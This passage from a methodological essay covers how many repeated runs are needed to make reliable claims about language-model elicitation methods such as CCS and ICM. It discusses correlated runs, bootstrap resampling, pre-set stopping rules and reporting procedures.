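Bouthillier and colleagues express the same problem with correlations. If k runs each have variance V and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k

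As k grows, the first term shrinks to zero but the second approaches ρV. In the example, V is 64 + 9 = 73 and ρ for runs on the same prompt is 64/73, or 0.88. Thirty such runs therefore give only about as much information as 1.1 independent runs.

They measured these effects on five supervised tasks covering images, text and protein fragments, using 200 runs for each source of variation in training. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, and changing a network's starting weights generally caused less than half as much. When they varied only the starting weights, even a large number of runs was equivalent to at most about two fully independent runs. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search (the automatic tuning of settings such as the learning rate), the runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

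The proportions are probably different for CCS, whose results can depend heavily on the probe's starting point, but the recommendation to vary as many things as possible still applies. A study that changes only the starting point measures how well the optimizer works on one set of activations. To support a general claim about the method, the study should also vary the prompt and the sample of questions.

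### What to repeat for a closed-form method

Since rerunning a closed-form method on the same activations changes nothing, the analyst should redraw the questions and rewrite the prompt.

The analyst can redraw questions by sampling from the dataset with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. Each sample will leave out about 37% of the questions, and the analyst can test on those. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer this to cross-validation, which they say underestimates the variance because its training sets overlap. Both texts in a contrast pair must go in the same set, whether training or test, and so should closely related questions. Otherwise near-copies of the test questions will appear in the training set.

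Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions in activation space that separate examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, redrew the random ones, and examined how much the direction changed. In theory and in experiments on images, tables, text and image–text models, the variance of the direction fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Ten times as many random examples therefore reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about three.

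For a score based on the direction, however, the variance levelled off in most settings as N grew. The score is the share of inputs for which moving along the direction would increase the model's support for a certain class, such as "zebra". Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off to borderline inputs, for which the direction has almost no effect. A tiny change in the direction can reverse the sign of that effect, and the score counts only the sign. Averaging the score over several independent draws still reduced the variance, in inverse proportion to the number of draws.

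A probe's yes-or-no answers also depend only on a sign, so using more questions in elicitation might similarly stabilize the direction while a few borderline answers keep changing. Wenkmann and Garreau's results favour using all the questions at once to find a direction for editing a model, but averaging over several smaller draws to get a stable count of "Yes" answers.

Concept vectors use labeled examples, and the theory assumes that the direction settles as the data grows. An unsupervised method with two nearly equal eigenvalues may instead jump between two features, so the analyst should look at each draw's answers before averaging. Wenkmann and Garreau also warn that the number of examples needed can change with the model and the layer.

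### Stopping early

Adding runs until the result looks good makes false claims more likely, because each look at the data is another chance for a good result to appear by luck. An analyst can still stop early without this problem by fixing the stopping rule in advance.

To support the claim that a method fails less than 5% of the time, an analyst can run it up to 59 times, stopping at the first failure, and make the claim only if all 59 runs succeed. A method that fails 5% of the time or more has less than a 5% chance of passing. An unreliable method usually needs far fewer than 59 runs to fail the test. If one run in five fails, for example, the first failure comes at the fifth run on average.

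For average accuracy, the analyst can plan to check the interval after 10, 20 and 30 runs and stop once it is narrow enough. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each check should be allowed a third of that rate, which means using a 98.3% interval instead of a 95% one. With a standard deviation of 14 points, the interval is ±13 points after 10 runs and ±6.5 after 30, compared with ±10 and ±5 if only one check is planned. The runs should vary in everything the claim covers. For example, if the claim is about prompts in general, each run needs a new prompt as well as a new seed.

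Ten runs is a sensible minimum for the first look, given how often three runs can all fall into the same group.

### A reporting procedure

These calculations suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the first run, write down the claim, the definition of a failure, the way of choosing the sign, and the stopping rule.
2. Vary the prompt and the sample of questions along with the seed. Three seeds on each of ten prompts is a reasonable start for a cheap method.
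3. Show the result of every run, along with the lowest, median and highest accuracy if labels are available. Give the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate.
4. Report the agreement between each pair of runs, corrected for chance. This shows whether the runs form groups, even without labels.
5. Publish each run's answers and loss, and the restarts that the method discarded.
6. Record the model version, prompts, layer, token, software and hardware.

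Thirty runs form 435 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each run belongs to 29 of them. To compute a confidence interval for average agreement, the analyst should resample whole runs, not pairs.

Publishing the seed doesn't replace any of this. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed doesn't show whether the method would do well with other seeds. The same seed may also fail to reproduce the original result. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results on different models of graphics processor and different versions of the same software. On one of their five tasks, they couldn't make training exactly repeatable even with every seed fixed. For company-hosted models, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using a fixed model version, or stating that the provider doesn't offer one.

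### The objection from cost

Repeated runs can be expensive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that three runs cost roughly three times as much as one, before any change of prompt. In reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that a reliable estimate of the median score took about 50 to 100 runs, more than most research projects can afford.

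Compute is a weak objection to requiring many runs of CCS, because its probes take little compute to train. New prompts require new activations, but collecting them takes only one forward pass per text. Closed-form methods take just as little compute to repeat.

The objection is much more serious for ICM, because 59 searches at three hours each would take about a week. Smaller searches would help. Labelling 64 examples takes about a sixteenth of the model calls needed for 256, so 32 small searches use about as many calls as two large ones. But results from small searches may not vary by the same amount as results from full ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against using a variance estimate from another model or set of tasks, and the size of the search could matter as well. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM on Alpaca, accuracy rose before it collapsed, so a smaller search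 might have ended before the collapse. Small searches are still useful for finding unreliable methods, though consistent results from them wouldn't show that the full search is reliable.

Another way to save compute is to do the hyperparameter search once and vary everything else. This took Bouthillier and colleagues 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for each of 100 runs, and it gave a much better estimate than varying only the starting weights. An ICM analyst could similarly choose α once and use the remaining compute for new searches with different seeds and questions, though the results would then apply only to that value of α.

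When even this takes too much compute, the analyst can make a weaker claim. Three successful searches show that ICM can work on a task, but they don't rule out a failure rate of 60%. A paper that reports three searches can include this caveat in one sentence.
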